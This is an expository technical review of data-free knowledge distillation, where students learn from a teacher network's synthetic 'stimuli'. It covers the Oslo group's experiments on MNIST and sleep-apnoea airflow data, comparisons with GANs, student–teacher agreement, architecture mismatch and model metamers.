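Lanzillotta and colleagues also found larger gains at higher temperatures. The Oslo students learned from the plain softmax output. When the chosen class has more than 0.90 of the probability, the other nine classes share less than 0.10, and mistakes in how the student divides this remainder barely affect its loss. A temperature of 4 would turn the label (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) into about (0.22, 0.59, 0.19), and the student would also have to match the smaller probabilities. Soft labels may therefore help more than the Oslo results show.

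Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest in the longer study that soft labels also act as regularisation, meaning that they keep the student from fitting its training set too closely. They give two observations from MNIST. The training loss on stimuli never fell to zero, and the loss on the validation set (examples held back to monitor training) stayed unusually stable. The training loss is weak evidence. With soft labels, cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the labels themselves. For the label above, a student that copies the teacher perfectly still has a loss of

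$$-(0.02 \log 0.02 + 0.97 \log 0.97 + 0.01 \log 0.01) \approx 0.15$$

The loss can therefore be above zero even when the fit is perfect. The stable validation loss is much better evidence against overfitting, which would normally make that loss rise.

### Later results on digits and sleep recordings

The main experiments in the longer study all used soft labels. For each dataset, Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried different generation settings in a pre-study and kept those that gave the best average student performance over three runs. They then generated a new set of stimuli and trained the student on it five times from different starting weights. In the final version, they repeated the sleep experiments more often because each run used a new random test set and the scores varied more.

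The MNIST experiment used 60,000 generated stimuli. The apnoea classifiers worked on nasal airflow, reduced to one measurement per second, so each minute is a list of 60 numbers. The Apnea-ECG experiment used eight recordings of seven to ten hours from a sleep laboratory, and its teacher was a multilayer perceptron. The teacher for the A3 recordings, which the patients made at home, was a convolutional network that slides its filters along the signal. The first version of the study used 20,000 stimuli for each of these two datasets, which is several times the number of real minutes in the Apnea-ECG recordings but less than a tenth of the number in A3.

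The table gives the scores of students with the teacher's architecture, including those that trained on images or signals from a GAN.

| Dataset and measure | Real data | Stimuli | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.20% | 98.64% | 97.63% |
| Apnea-ECG, kappa | 0.883 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| A3, kappa | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.547 |

For A3, the student scores 0.5882 and the real-data reference scores 0.6164, so the student reaches 95% of the reference, with a gap of 0.028. The reported variation between runs was 0.0045 for the student and 0.0033 for the reference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small for a student trained without any real breathing data. The reference is reasonable but not the best available, as the study cites a published kappa of 0.646 for the same signal.

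The A3 student falls short almost entirely because it raises more false alarms. Out of 1,000 normal minutes, a student trained on stimuli raises 80 false alarms and one trained on real data raises 66. Out of 1,000 minutes with an apnoea, the student trained on stimuli finds 646 and the one trained on real data finds 651, a difference well within the variation between runs. For home screening, extra false alarms may be better than extra missed apnoeas, since a false alarm leads to a further test, whereas a missed apnoea may lead to no follow-up.

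On MNIST the student's score corresponds to 136 errors on the 10,000 test digits, 70% more than the reference's 80. The retained share is still 99.4%, but it is not very informative when both scores are close to 100%. The student's accuracy also varied by 0.24 points between runs, against 0.02 for students trained on real digits. All five students learned from the same stimuli, so the variation came from their training alone, and a single student may score somewhat above or below the average.

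The gap on MNIST fell from 1.4 points in 2019 to 0.56, with 60,000 stimuli and soft labels in both cases. The group had by then changed the generation procedure, the teacher's architecture and the way it chose settings, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The 2019 paper gives earlier results for Apnea-ECG but reports them inconsistently. Nikolaidis and colleagues divided the eight patients into two teams of four and trained a teacher and a student for each. The abstract gives accuracies of 86.1% and 89.5% for the students and 89.5% and 91.1% for their teachers. The results table has the same student scores but puts the teachers at 86.69% and 92.49%. The abstract's teacher figures seem to come from the wrong cells of the table, where 89.5% is a student's score and 91.07% belongs to a different network, whose task was to identify which team a recording came from. If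 the table is right, the students trailed their teachers by 0.6 and 3.0 points rather than 3.4 and 1.6. Either way the students came close to their teachers, but the later experiments are a better guide because the group repeated them and used kappa.

In both papers, the test minutes are a random sample from the same recordings as the training minutes. Minutes from one patient resemble each other, so a classifier may do well on the test partly because it has learned these patients' breathing. This applies to the real-data reference too, so it need not change the gap much. But the kappas overstate how well any of these classifiers would do for a new user at home. In a later experiment on sleep stages, the group kept two patients out of the training data.

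### Stimuli against generative models

The usual way to replace a private dataset is to train a generative model on it and release the model's output. For comparison, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a conditional Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, which trains more reliably than the original GAN and can generate examples of a chosen class. They gave the GAN's generator about the same size and structure as the teacher and chose its settings in the same kind of pre-study. On all three datasets, the student trained on stimuli did better than the one trained on GAN images. On MNIST, the student trained on stimuli made 136 errors per 10,000 digits, compared with 237 for the student trained on GAN images.

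A variational autoencoder did much worse on the sleep data. The student trained on its output reached a kappa of 0.496 on Apnea-ECG, mainly because it mistook about 362 in 1,000 normal minutes for apnoeas, compared with 74 for the student trained on stimuli. On A3, the group couldn't get the autoencoder to produce a set that a student could learn from, even though its training losses fell.

Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each network has to learn. The teacher is trained only to tell the classes apart, whereas a GAN has to reproduce everything that makes an example look real, including much that has nothing to do with the class. A classifier should therefore hold more information about the classes than a GAN with the same number of weights, and a set of stimuli could pass more of that information to a student. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate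 the effect, because only the stimuli came with soft labels. Each GAN image had a hard label, the class the GAN had been asked to generate.

In 2019, students trained on 60,000 stimuli with hard labels reached between 95.5% and 95.7%, while the student trained on GAN images with hard labels reached 97.63%. The figures come from different papers with different teachers and generators, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure, but they suggest that stimuli without soft labels might have done worse than GAN images on MNIST. The group that used stimuli also reports a steep drop for all students when it used hard labels. The missing experiment is to train the student again on GAN images with the teacher's soft labels. If stimuli still did better, their advantage would come from the images, but if they did worse, it would come from the labels, and a data owner with both a teacher and a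 GAN could get a better student by combining them.

The size limit also puts the GAN at a disadvantage. Its task is harder than the teacher's, so a fair comparison for someone who wants the best dataset would allow it a larger network. The group thinks the margin on Apnea-ECG was wide because the GAN, which was a multilayer perceptron there, failed to capture the important features of the signal. This result is a reason to prefer stimuli to this GAN, but it is weak evidence about generative models in general, which have improved greatly since.

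On A3, the choice of student depends on which kind of mistake one wants to avoid. The student trained on GAN signals detected 696 of 1,000 apnoea minutes, more than the students trained on stimuli or real data, but it also raised 132 false alarms per 1,000 normal minutes. Kappa compares the students at only one balance each between missed apnoeas and false alarms. Changing the probability required to report an apnoea shifts that balance. Comparing the students across all such cut-offs would show whether the one trained on stimuli is better everywhere or only at this point.

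### Where real data entered the procedure

None of the students trained on a real example, but real data still influenced the results. The acceptance thresholds came from the teacher's responses to real examples, and the largest and smallest real measurements set the range of the medical stimuli. These steps don't undermine the claim that the method works, since the hospital already has the data and can carry them out before it releases anything, but they do disclose a few summary figures about the data.

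The choice of settings in the pre-study matters more. Nikolaidis and colleagues judged each configuration by how well its students did on real data. A hospital could do the same, but the user's student will not be among those it tried. The first version of the study says the pre-study also included the testing step, so test scores may have influenced the settings, as they had influenced the size of the set in 2019. The group reports large differences between configurations, so this could have inflated the scores by a sizeable amount compared with a gap of half a percentage point on MNIST.

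Training the students also relied on a real validation set. The program saved each student's weights at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on validation data. Someone who has only the stimuli can't do this. They could hold back some stimuli for validation, but a student's accuracy on stimuli is a poor guide to its accuracy on real data. On MNIST, the validation loss stayed stable with longer training, which suggests that the stopping point matters little and that students would lose little accuracy without real validation data. The hospital could also publish a recommended number of training steps. There is no comparable evidence for the sleep data, and the simplest check would be to report the last saved version's score alongside the best version's.

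The owner therefore still needs real data, but the user needs none apart from this validation set. This is reasonable given the Oslo project's plans for the procedure.

A bigger limit on the evidence is that the tasks are small and simple. Neither Oslo paper trains a student on stimuli made from colour photographs. In 2019 the group generated stimuli for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, but it used only about 100 at a time, and only to test whether people and other networks could guess the teacher's label. In harder tasks, the examples in a class vary more in appearance and a stimulus can go wrong in more ways, so the gaps may not be as small as they are on digits and airflow signals.

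### Agreement between student and teacher

A student can score as well as its teacher and still make different decisions. To find out, one has to measure agreement, the share of inputs for which both choose the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c h_T^{(c)}(x_i) = \arg\max_c h_S^{(c)}(x_i)\big]$$

The term in brackets counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't. True labels play no part in this. If the teacher's accuracy is $a$ and the student's is $b$, the agreement has to lie between two limits:

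$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

For given accuracies, agreement between teacher and student is lowest when the two never err on the same input, and highest when the weaker classifier repeats all the mistakes of the stronger one and adds some of its own. For MNIST these limits are close together. The teacher's accuracy was 99.08% and the student's 98.64%, so they must agree on at least 97.7% of the test digits. On A3, classifiers trained on real data reached 86.4% and the student 85.2%. If the teacher matched those classifiers, agreement could be anywhere from 71.6% to 98.8%. At the lower end, the two would give different answers for more than a quarter of all minutes, which could not be detected from their accuracies alone.

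Disagreement between student and teacher matters to a hospital that has examined its teacher carefully and wants users to have an equivalent model. Disagreements scattered over the night may cancel out, but if they are concentrated in a few patients, those patients could get a different diagnosis. The Oslo papers compare students and teachers by their scores on real data rather than by how often they agree.

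Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often students agreed with teachers of the same architecture in ordinary distillation. On MNIST they used weak teachers, trained on only 200 digits and about 85% accurate, because a good teacher makes so few mistakes on digits that nearly any good student would agree with it. The students trained on these teachers' soft labels for all 60,000 training digits and up to 700,000 more images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, they agreed with their teachers on over 99% of the test digits. Two unrelated classifiers with 85% accuracy could agree on as few as 70%, so the students had copied the teachers' mistakes as well as their correct answers.

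On CIFAR-100, students did not copy their teacher closely, even though they had the same architecture and learned from real photographs. In ten trials with a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, students chose the same class as their teacher for 77.2% of the test images on average. The teacher's accuracy was 70.5%. Starting the student from the same initial weights as the teacher made no difference. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a larger student on the averaged probabilities of five networks, and the best of many training methods brought agreement to 86%.

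Two good classifiers agree on many inputs simply because both are right, so a student's agreement with its teacher has to be compared with a baseline. Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way but from a different, independent teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. In many cases it agreed almost as often as the first student did, even though it had never seen the original teacher's labels. Much of the agreement in such cases reflects general competence, and only the first student's additional agreement shows that it learned something specific to its teacher.

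A lack of suitable training images contributes to the mismatch, but the more basic problem Stanton and colleagues found is that the students didn't match the teacher even on the images they trained on. With a ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was about 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A student with the teacher's architecture can copy it perfectly, but gradient descent finds that solution only if it starts nearby. Stanton and colleagues showed this by starting students from a weighted average of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained students still disagreed substantially with the teacher, but at 37.5% they agreed almost completely.

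This weakens the theoretical reassurance that an identical architecture offers. It may be a particular problem for stimuli, since Stanton and colleagues also found that adding GAN images to the training set raised agreement on test images but made the training images harder to match. Adding random noise or photographs from an unrelated dataset made the students worse by every measure. Stimuli are less like real data than GAN images are but, unlike noise, they are made to produce a strong response in the teacher. For tasks harder than classifying digits, it is still unknown where their effect falls between those of GAN images and noise.

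Students that agree more with their teacher perform better in some settings but not in others, so neither accuracy nor agreement can substitute for the other as a measure. When one ResNet-56 was distilled into another, using more GAN images increased the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy, because a less faithful student had been more accurate than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues repeated the measurement with training sets of many sizes. The students that gained most from distillation, compared with training on true labels, also gained most in agreement, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant link between agreement and performance, and a negative link on two sets of arithmetic problems.

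The Oslo data contain one hint of how much two networks with equal scores can differ. Nikolaidis and colleagues trained a second network with the teacher's architecture on real digits. It recognised 99.2% of the test digits but agreed with the teacher on only 79.4% of the stimuli. The two must nearly always agree on real digits, so the difference shows up only on unfamiliar inputs. A home recording with a loose sensor is also an unfamiliar input. The hospital could measure agreement on real data just by running its test recordings through the teacher and the student and counting the matches, with a student from a second, independently trained teacher as the baseline.

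## What is lost when the student differs from the teacher

A student can differ from its teacher in size (the number of filters and neurons in each layer), layer design (the number and type of layers, and the operations between them) or learning algorithm (a random forest, for example). On digits, halving the student's size lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while switching to another learning algorithm lowered it by more than fifty points. Changes to the layer design ranged from harmless to very damaging.

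### Seven students in the first experiment

In 2019, Nikolaidis and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 60,000 digit stimuli with hard labels and tested them on real digits. The teacher was a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers and two dense layers, the kind used in a multilayer perceptron. A pooling step after each convolutional layer shrank the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The table gives percentage accuracy.

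| Student | Trained on real digits | Trained on stimuli | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the teacher | 99.30 | 95.51 | 3.79 |
| Half the filters and neurons | 99.23 | 95.11 | 4.12 |
| Larger, with other pooling and activation functions | 99.42 | 94.53 | 4.89 |
| Smallest convolutional network | 98.89 | 91.80 | 7.09 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.80 | 48.91 | 45.89 |
| Support vector machine | 94.04 | 39.71 | 54.33 |
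| Random forest | 92.12 | 23.20 | 68.92 |

The seven classifiers score within about seven points of each other when trained on real digits, but their scores span 72 points when they are trained on stimuli. The random forest then scores not far above the 10% it would get by guessing.

The half-size student scores 0.4 points lower than the identical one, which is about as much as either score varied between runs. The smallest network is only 0.4 points worse than the identical one when trained on real digits, but 3.7 points worse when trained on stimuli, so a network can be large enough for the task and still too small to learn it well from stimuli. The larger student has one more convolutional layer and one more dense layer than the teacher, uses average pooling instead of max pooling, and has a different activation function. Together, these changes lowered the score by one point, so none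 of them is likely to matter much by itself.

Larger sets of stimuli don't seem to have made the weak students accurate. With 180,000 stimuli, hard labels and random acceptance thresholds, the half-size student rose to 96.17%, about half a percentage point behind the identical one. With 120,000 stimuli and soft labels it reached 97.84%, 0.3 points behind. The group also reran the other classifiers with random thresholds and saw no big differences in performance. It gave no figures for these runs, but a random forest at 23% would have needed a very large improvement to be useful.

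### A dense network that did better

In the longer study, Nikolaidis and colleagues tried several students on a new set of 60,000 digit stimuli, this time with soft labels.

| Student | Trained on real digits | Trained on stimuli | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the teacher | 99.20 | 98.64 | 0.56 |
| Much narrower layers | 98.73 | 97.45 | 1.28 |
| One layer removed | 98.89 | 98.04 | 0.85 |
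| Two layers removed | 98.68 | 94.86 | 3.82 |
| Large dense network | 98.3 | 81.06 | 17.24 |
| Support vector machine | 94.42 | 39.96 | 54.46 |
| Random forest | 96.81 | 30.82 | 65.99 |

The dense network, a multilayer perceptron, reached 81.06%, but this figure is not comparable with the 48.91% of 2019. The 2019 perceptron was small, with three hidden layers, and reached only 94.80% even on real digits, whereas the later one was large and reached 98.3%. The group had also switched from hard to soft labels and changed both the teacher and the method of generating stimuli. Any of these differences could account for part of the 32-point gain.

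The support vector machine's score changed by only a quarter of a point after the same change of teacher and stimuli. An ordinary support vector machine trains on one class per example, so it could not have used the soft labels (the study doesn't describe how the group labelled the stimuli for it). The perceptron's gain therefore probably came from the soft labels or its larger size, not from better stimuli. This evidence is weak because the support vector machine may not have been set up the same way both times. Training the large dense network on hard labels and the small one on soft labels would separate the effects of labels and size.

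Even the better result is poor, since the dense network makes about eleven times as many errors when trained on stimuli as when trained on real digits.

### Narrower layers and missing layers

Four of the students in the longer study are trimmed versions of the teacher, and the group also tested them on the sleep recordings. One has half the filters and neurons in each layer, and another has about a quarter. A third lacks the last hidden dense layer, and the fourth lacks both that layer and the one before it. The table gives the real-data reference kappa to the left of each arrow, the kappa with stimuli to the right, and the gap, calculated before rounding, in brackets.

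| Student | Apnea-ECG | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the teacher | 0.883 → 0.855 (0.028) | 0.616 → 0.588 (0.028) |
| Half the width | 0.881 → 0.827 (0.053) | 0.620 → 0.582 (0.038) |
| A quarter of the width | 0.872 → 0.834 (0.039) | 0.602 → 0.567 (0.035) |
| One layer removed | 0.866 → 0.837 (0.029) | 0.623 → 0.598 (0.026) |
| Two layers removed | 0.878 → 0.821 (0.057) | 0.626 → 0.543 (0.083) |

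Students that differ more from their teacher do not always score lower. On A3, the student with one layer removed did slightly better than the identical student (0.598 against 0.588). The shorter network is also slightly better when trained on real data, by almost the same margin, which makes this result less surprising. On Apnea-ECG, the quarter-width student beat the half-width one, but by no more than the scores varied between runs.

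Removing two layers did far more harm on A3 and on digits. On A3, the size of the network can't be the reason. Going by the layer sizes in the study's appendix, the quarter-width student has about 2,800 weights and the student with two layers removed has about 10,400, yet the larger one scores lower after training on stimuli. After training on real data, it scores higher. The teachers for A3 and digits were both convolutional, and in both cases one of the two missing layers is convolutional. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from losing that layer or from losing any two layers. On Apnea-ECG, where the teacher and all the students were dense networks, removing two layers was about as harmful as halving the width, which suggests that the harm on A3 and digits came from losing the convolutional layer.

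On A3, accuracy fell only from 85.2% for the identical student to 84.7% for the student with two layers removed. But out of 1,000 minutes with an apnoea, the shortened student found 542 and the identical one found 646. The same shortened design found 649 when trained on real recordings. Someone who shortened the network to fit a cheap device and checked only its accuracy would not notice that it missed nearly half of the apnoeas.

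Students trained on GAN output mostly lost less performance from the same change. On digits, removing two layers lowered their score by 0.6 points, against 3.8 for students trained on stimuli. This reversed the ranking, with 97.05% for GAN images and 94.86% for stimuli. On A3, the GAN-trained student lost 0.010 in kappa and the stimulus-trained one lost 0.045, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. The exception was Apnea-ECG, where the GAN-trained student lost slightly more (0.041 against 0.034). For convolutional teachers, stimuli are therefore the better choice when the student's design is close to the teacher's, and realistic images become more attractive as the two designs diverge.

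### Whether other classifiers recognise the stimuli

Nikolaidis and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They trained classifiers on real digits and tested them on 10,000 stimuli, counting an answer as correct if it matched the class the teacher had been driven towards. Three people also classified 100 stimuli and, for comparison, 100 real digits. The last column of the table repeats the scores of students trained on stimuli.

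| Classifier | Real digits | Stimuli | Real digits, after training on stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the teacher | 99.20 | 79.39 | 98.64 |
| Dense network | 97.69 | 38.84 | 81.06 |
| Random forest | 96.69 | 28.85 | 30.82 |
| Support vector machine | 93.91 | 26.78 | 39.96 |
| People | 97.00 | 17.30 | |

People did worst on the stimuli, with 17.3% accuracy, although they were nearly as good as the dense network on real digits. Guessing would give 10%, so the stimuli are not quite meaningless to people.

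The group saw a strong correlation between the two tests. The classifiers that recognised the fewest stimuli were also the worst students. But this rests on four classifiers, and the last two swap places between the tests. The swap may be partly due to the use of different support vector machines, since the one in the recognition test could draw only straight boundaries between classes and the one trained on stimuli could draw curved ones. Scores also differ greatly between the tests. The dense network recognised 39% of the stimuli, but when trained on them, it recognised 81% of real digits. A classifier that can't recognise the stimuli at first learns from their labels how the teacher classifies them, so a low recognition score is a useful warning that a classifier may be a poor student, but it doesn't predict the student's score.

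The 2019 paper contains a similar test on colour photographs, with a convolutional teacher that was 86.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. Nikolaidis and colleagues made 100 stimuli, ten per class, each with a teacher confidence of at least 99%. A second network with the teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on 89 of them. Two deeper convolutional networks agreed on 75 and 69, and five people agreed on 16 to 40. On real photographs the three networks were 88 to 91% accurate and the people 84 to 93%. Changing the convolutional design therefore reduced agreement with the teacher much less than replacing the network with a person.

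They then made 100 more stimuli with the extra steps that push the teacher's internal activations away from those of real examples. Agreement fell to 75% for the network with the teacher's architecture and to between 12 and 29% for the people. For the two deeper networks it fell to 51% and 67%, so the one that had been slightly ahead was now clearly behind. With 100 images, each percentage is uncertain by four or five points, so the original order of the two deeper networks may have been due to chance.

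### Fooling examples and hidden messages

To summarise such results for a whole group of classifiers, the 2019 paper defines two measures. Let $S$ be a group of $N$ classifiers, people included, that all do well on real data, and let $h_T(x)$ be the class that the teacher chooses for an input $x$. The input is a fooling example for the group if more than half of its members choose a different class from the teacher:

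$$\big|\{h_i \in S : h_i(x) \neq h_T(x)\}\big| > \frac{N}{2}$$

A fooling example $x$ is a hidden message if a chosen network $h_s$ outside the group agrees with the teacher, so that $h_s(x) = h_T(x)$. The name comes from the idea that one network could pass a class to another without most other networks detecting it.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $h_s$ was the second network with the teacher's architecture. One group was the two deeper networks, and the other was the five people. The table gives percentages of images.

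| Images | Networks: fooling | Networks: hidden | People: fooling | People: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 8.4 | 2.4 | 9 | 5 |
| Stimuli | 11 | 9 | 81 | 74 |
| Stimuli pushed away from real examples | 21 | 11 | 89 | 67 |

The last row is uncertain for the networks, because the paper's conclusion gives 18% and 14% instead of 21% and 11%.

The real photographs are a necessary baseline because the teacher misclassifies about 13% of them. Most other classifiers will disagree with it on those, so a good share of the fooling examples among photographs are probably just the teacher's mistakes. Ordinary stimuli fool the other convolutional networks only slightly more often than photographs do (11% against 8.4%). The difference is clearer for the hidden messages. When both deeper networks disagreed with the teacher about a photograph, the network with the teacher's architecture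 agreed with the teacher less than a third of the time. For stimuli, it did so in 9 cases out of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that two networks with the same architecture share something that other good networks lack, even when they start from different random weights.

The measures depend on group size, because "more than half" means both of two members but at least three of five. But group size explains little of the difference between networks and people here. Five networks as good as the two deeper ones, with independent errors, would produce about 14% fooling examples, far below 81%.

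### Recognition depends on how the images are made

Networks of a different design can recognise images made from one network, although the Oslo tests might suggest otherwise. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) showed this on ImageNet in *Dreaming to Distill*. They made images from a ResNet-50 in two ways and tested them on four other convolutional networks. DeepDream, the simpler method, adds only mild penalties on large pixel values and on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The other networks recognised between 6.7% and 28.0% of its images. DeepInversion also keeps the averages and variances of the ResNet-50's internal activations close to those stored from its training data, and recognition rose to between 80.1% and 94.4%. The same four networks were tested both times and the ResNet-50 itself recognised every image, so the improvement came entirely from the images. The Oslo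 generator has neither kind of penalty.

All five of those networks were convolutional. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to vision transformers and to image networks built from perceptron layers. DeepInversion doesn't work on these because they store no such averages. The paper's method starts from a small patch, enlarges it in stages, and randomly shifts the image and its colours at every step, so that only patterns that remain effective under these changes can raise the class score. Ghiasi and colleagues used a vision transformer to make one image for each ImageNet class, then tested the images on many convolutional, transformer and perceptron models. On average, these models recognised 77.0% of the images, compared with 35.2% of DeepDream images made from the same transformer.

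Images from ResMLP, a perceptron model, were recognised less often. Average accuracy was 49.2% with Plug-In Inversion and 51.3% with DeepDream, though most individual models did better with Plug-In Inversion. A network without convolutions can therefore produce images that other types of network recognise, at least with the right constraints. But an average over so many models doesn't show whether transformers recognise a transformer's images better than convolutional networks do, the comparison that matters most for choosing a student.

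In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. An optimiser makes a model metamer by changing noise until the activations in one layer of a network match those caused by a real image. This constrains the image much more than exciting a single output neuron does, so metamers give a stricter test. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers from ten image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. For metamers from the last layers, people's accuracy was close to chance, while the network that had produced them recognised them as well as real images. A penalty on rough textures made the metamers somewhat easier for people to recognise, and adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered to mislead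 it, helped more. Neither made them as recognisable as photographs.

Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks could recognise them too. They concluded that each network ignores some differences between images that the task gives it no reason to ignore, and that these peculiarities make its metamers unrecognisable to people and other networks. Even images that match hundreds of internal activations are poorly recognised, so the poor recognition of Oslo stimuli is not just a defect of the Oslo generator.

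If the loss comes from the peculiarities of single networks, making each image from several networks should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by cycling through a group of networks, taking ten optimisation steps on each before moving to the next. Even metamers from late layers were recognisable when they used four convolutional networks of different designs, but not when they used four ordinary transformers. The transformer result seems hard to reconcile with the 77% for Ghiasi and colleagues' transformer images, but the two studies used very different constraints, so it is too early to conclude that images from transformers generally transfer poorly.

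The result on convolutional groups suggests an experiment for the Oslo project, in which a hospital trains several teachers with different architectures and accepts a stimulus only if all of them classify it with high confidence. Such stimuli might suit a wider range of students, but they would take longer to generate. Neither Oslo paper tried this.

### Choosing a student

With stimuli from a convolutional teacher, the safest ways to save memory are to make the layers moderately narrower or to remove a hidden dense layer near the output. On digits, removing the hidden dense layer lowers accuracy by 0.6 points and reduces the number of weights from about 1.4 million to about 37,000, calculated from the layer sizes in the appendix. Changing the pooling or activation functions is probably safe too, although these changes were tested only in combination with extra layers. Replacing the convolutional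 layers with dense ones loses too much accuracy for most purposes, and support vector machines and random forests are not viable students.

These recommendations rest on limited evidence, because the group tried dissimilar learning algorithms only on digits. Nobody knows how badly a random forest would do on airflow signals. If the students in the group's pre-study were mostly networks like the teacher, generation settings chosen for a dense network or a support vector machine might narrow the performance gap. The hospital is best placed to check. Before releasing the stimuli, it could train a few likely designs on them, test the trained models on real recordings, and publish the results with the data.

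A user who needs a random forest could try training a convolutional student on the stimuli, using it to label recordings from their own sensor, and then training the forest on the labelled recordings. The forest would learn from real signals, but it would also copy the student's mistakes. This only works if the user can collect enough recordings, and the Oslo papers did not test it.

Every teacher for digits was convolutional, so the students that differed most from the teacher were also the ones without convolutional layers. They may have failed because they were unlike their teacher, or because classifiers without convolutional layers are bad at learning from unrealistic images whatever the source. To separate these explanations, one could make digit stimuli from a dense teacher and train both a dense and a convolutional student on them. The dense student should come closer to its real-data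 reference if resemblance to the teacher matters more, while the convolutional student should do better again if convolutional networks are better at learning from stimuli.

Neither Oslo paper tested a dense teacher with a different kind of student, since the dense teachers for Apnea-ECG and sleep stages had only dense students. Those students do show that dense networks can learn from stimuli. On Apnea-ECG, the student identical to its teacher lost 1.4 points of accuracy, compared with 17 for the dense student of a convolutional teacher on digits. This is only weak evidence that resemblance to the teacher explains the difference, because a minute of airflow is just 60 numbers and the task has only two classes. Plug-In Inversion generated images from networks without convolutions, but Ghiasi and colleagues tested only whether other models recognised the images, not whether a student could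 learn from them.

The swap is possible only between neural networks. A random forest can't be the teacher, because its output changes in jumps and gives the generator no gradient. The existing procedure would work unchanged if the teacher were a dense network.

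## Why resemblance to the teacher matters

In 2019, all seven Oslo students learned to classify the stimuli during training, yet their accuracy on real digits ranged from 23% to 96%. The weak students did learn their training set, so the explanation has to lie in how each student's rule extends from stimuli to real digits. The Oslo group suggests two causes: the student's inductive bias and the distance between the stimuli and real data. Research on adversarial examples adds predictive patterns that people can't see, and research on language models adds shared starting weights. More than one of these may be at work. (Some methods of data-free distillation also fail when a teacher stores no averages and variances of its activations, but the Oslo generator doesn't use these.)

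### Inductive bias

A set of 60,000 labelled stimuli fixes the answers at 60,000 points in a space of 784 dimensions. Countless rules give the same answers at those points but different answers elsewhere. The rule a learning method finds depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it favours before training. If a convolutional network learns from a stimulus that a certain slanted edge is evidence for a 7, it will detect that edge in other places too. A dense network has separate weights for every pixel, so it has to learn the edge again at each position.

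The teacher's outputs on stimuli also depend on its bias, because it never trained on anything like them. It extrapolates from digits to stimuli, and the student must then extrapolate from stimuli to digits. In the longer study, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a student with the teacher's bias can better capture the relationship between digits and stimuli. If they are right, convolutional layers have no special advantage, and with a dense teacher the convolutional student should do worse than the dense one.

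One experiment in the longer study puts a dense network in the teacher's role, although no student learns from it. The network learned to tell which patient a stretch of brain-wave recording came from, then labelled artificial recordings from a GAN. Two other classifiers, one dense and one convolutional, had learned to recognise the same patients from other parts of their recordings. On real recordings, the convolutional classifier did slightly better (a kappa of 0.440 against 0.414). On the GAN's recordings, the dense classifier agreed much better with the dense labeller (0.270 against 0.100), which the group attributes to their similar architecture. With recordings from a variational autoencoder, the difference was much smaller (0.263 against 0.226). The evidence is indirect, because the GAN was itself a dense network and its recordings were not stimuli.

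This explanation can fit almost any ranking of students after the fact, because whichever student does well can be said to have had a suitable bias. Testing it requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the students' scores, such as how often two networks trained on real data agree about unfamiliar images.

### Distance from the real data

A student trains on one distribution of inputs and is useful only on another. Let $q$ be the distribution of stimuli, $p$ the distribution of real digits, and $\ell$ a measure of how far the student's output $h_S(x)$ is from the teacher's output $h_T(x)$. Training lowers the first of these averages, but the user needs the second to be low:

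$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ell(h_S(x), h_T(x))\big] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(h_S(x), h_T(x))\big]$$

Both are zero if the student copies the teacher perfectly. Otherwise, the first can be tiny and the second large if the student's mistakes fall where there are many digits and few stimuli.

In 2019, Nikolaidis and colleagues explained how this could happen to a support vector machine. The teacher is confident in large regions that contain hardly any real digits. Because the generator enters these regions from many directions, it may fill places that have no digits and leave gaps where digits are common. A support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it, the support vectors, and these can be very different for stimuli and digits.

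The machine in the longer study used a radial kernel, which makes the problem easy to see. For two classes, its score for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

where $x_i$ are the support vectors, $y_i$ is their class (1 or −1), and $b$ and $\alpha_i$ are learned numbers. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly a support vector's influence falls with distance. If the influence is one half at some distance, it is only one sixteenth at twice that distance. A digit that lies far from every stimulus therefore gets a score close to $b$, whatever it looks like. The machine still classified 40% of the digits correctly, so this can't have happened to all of them.

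A random forest has a different difficulty because each step in its decision trees compares one pixel with a threshold. The outer pixels are black in nearly every real digit, but the stimuli can have high contrast all over the image. A tree trained on stimuli may therefore choose a threshold for an outer pixel, which sends almost every real digit down the same branch, whatever its class. Nikolaidis and colleagues add that forests and support vector machines work directly on the input values and can't build up intermediate features as a neural network does. The dense network scored much higher than either, which fits this explanation.

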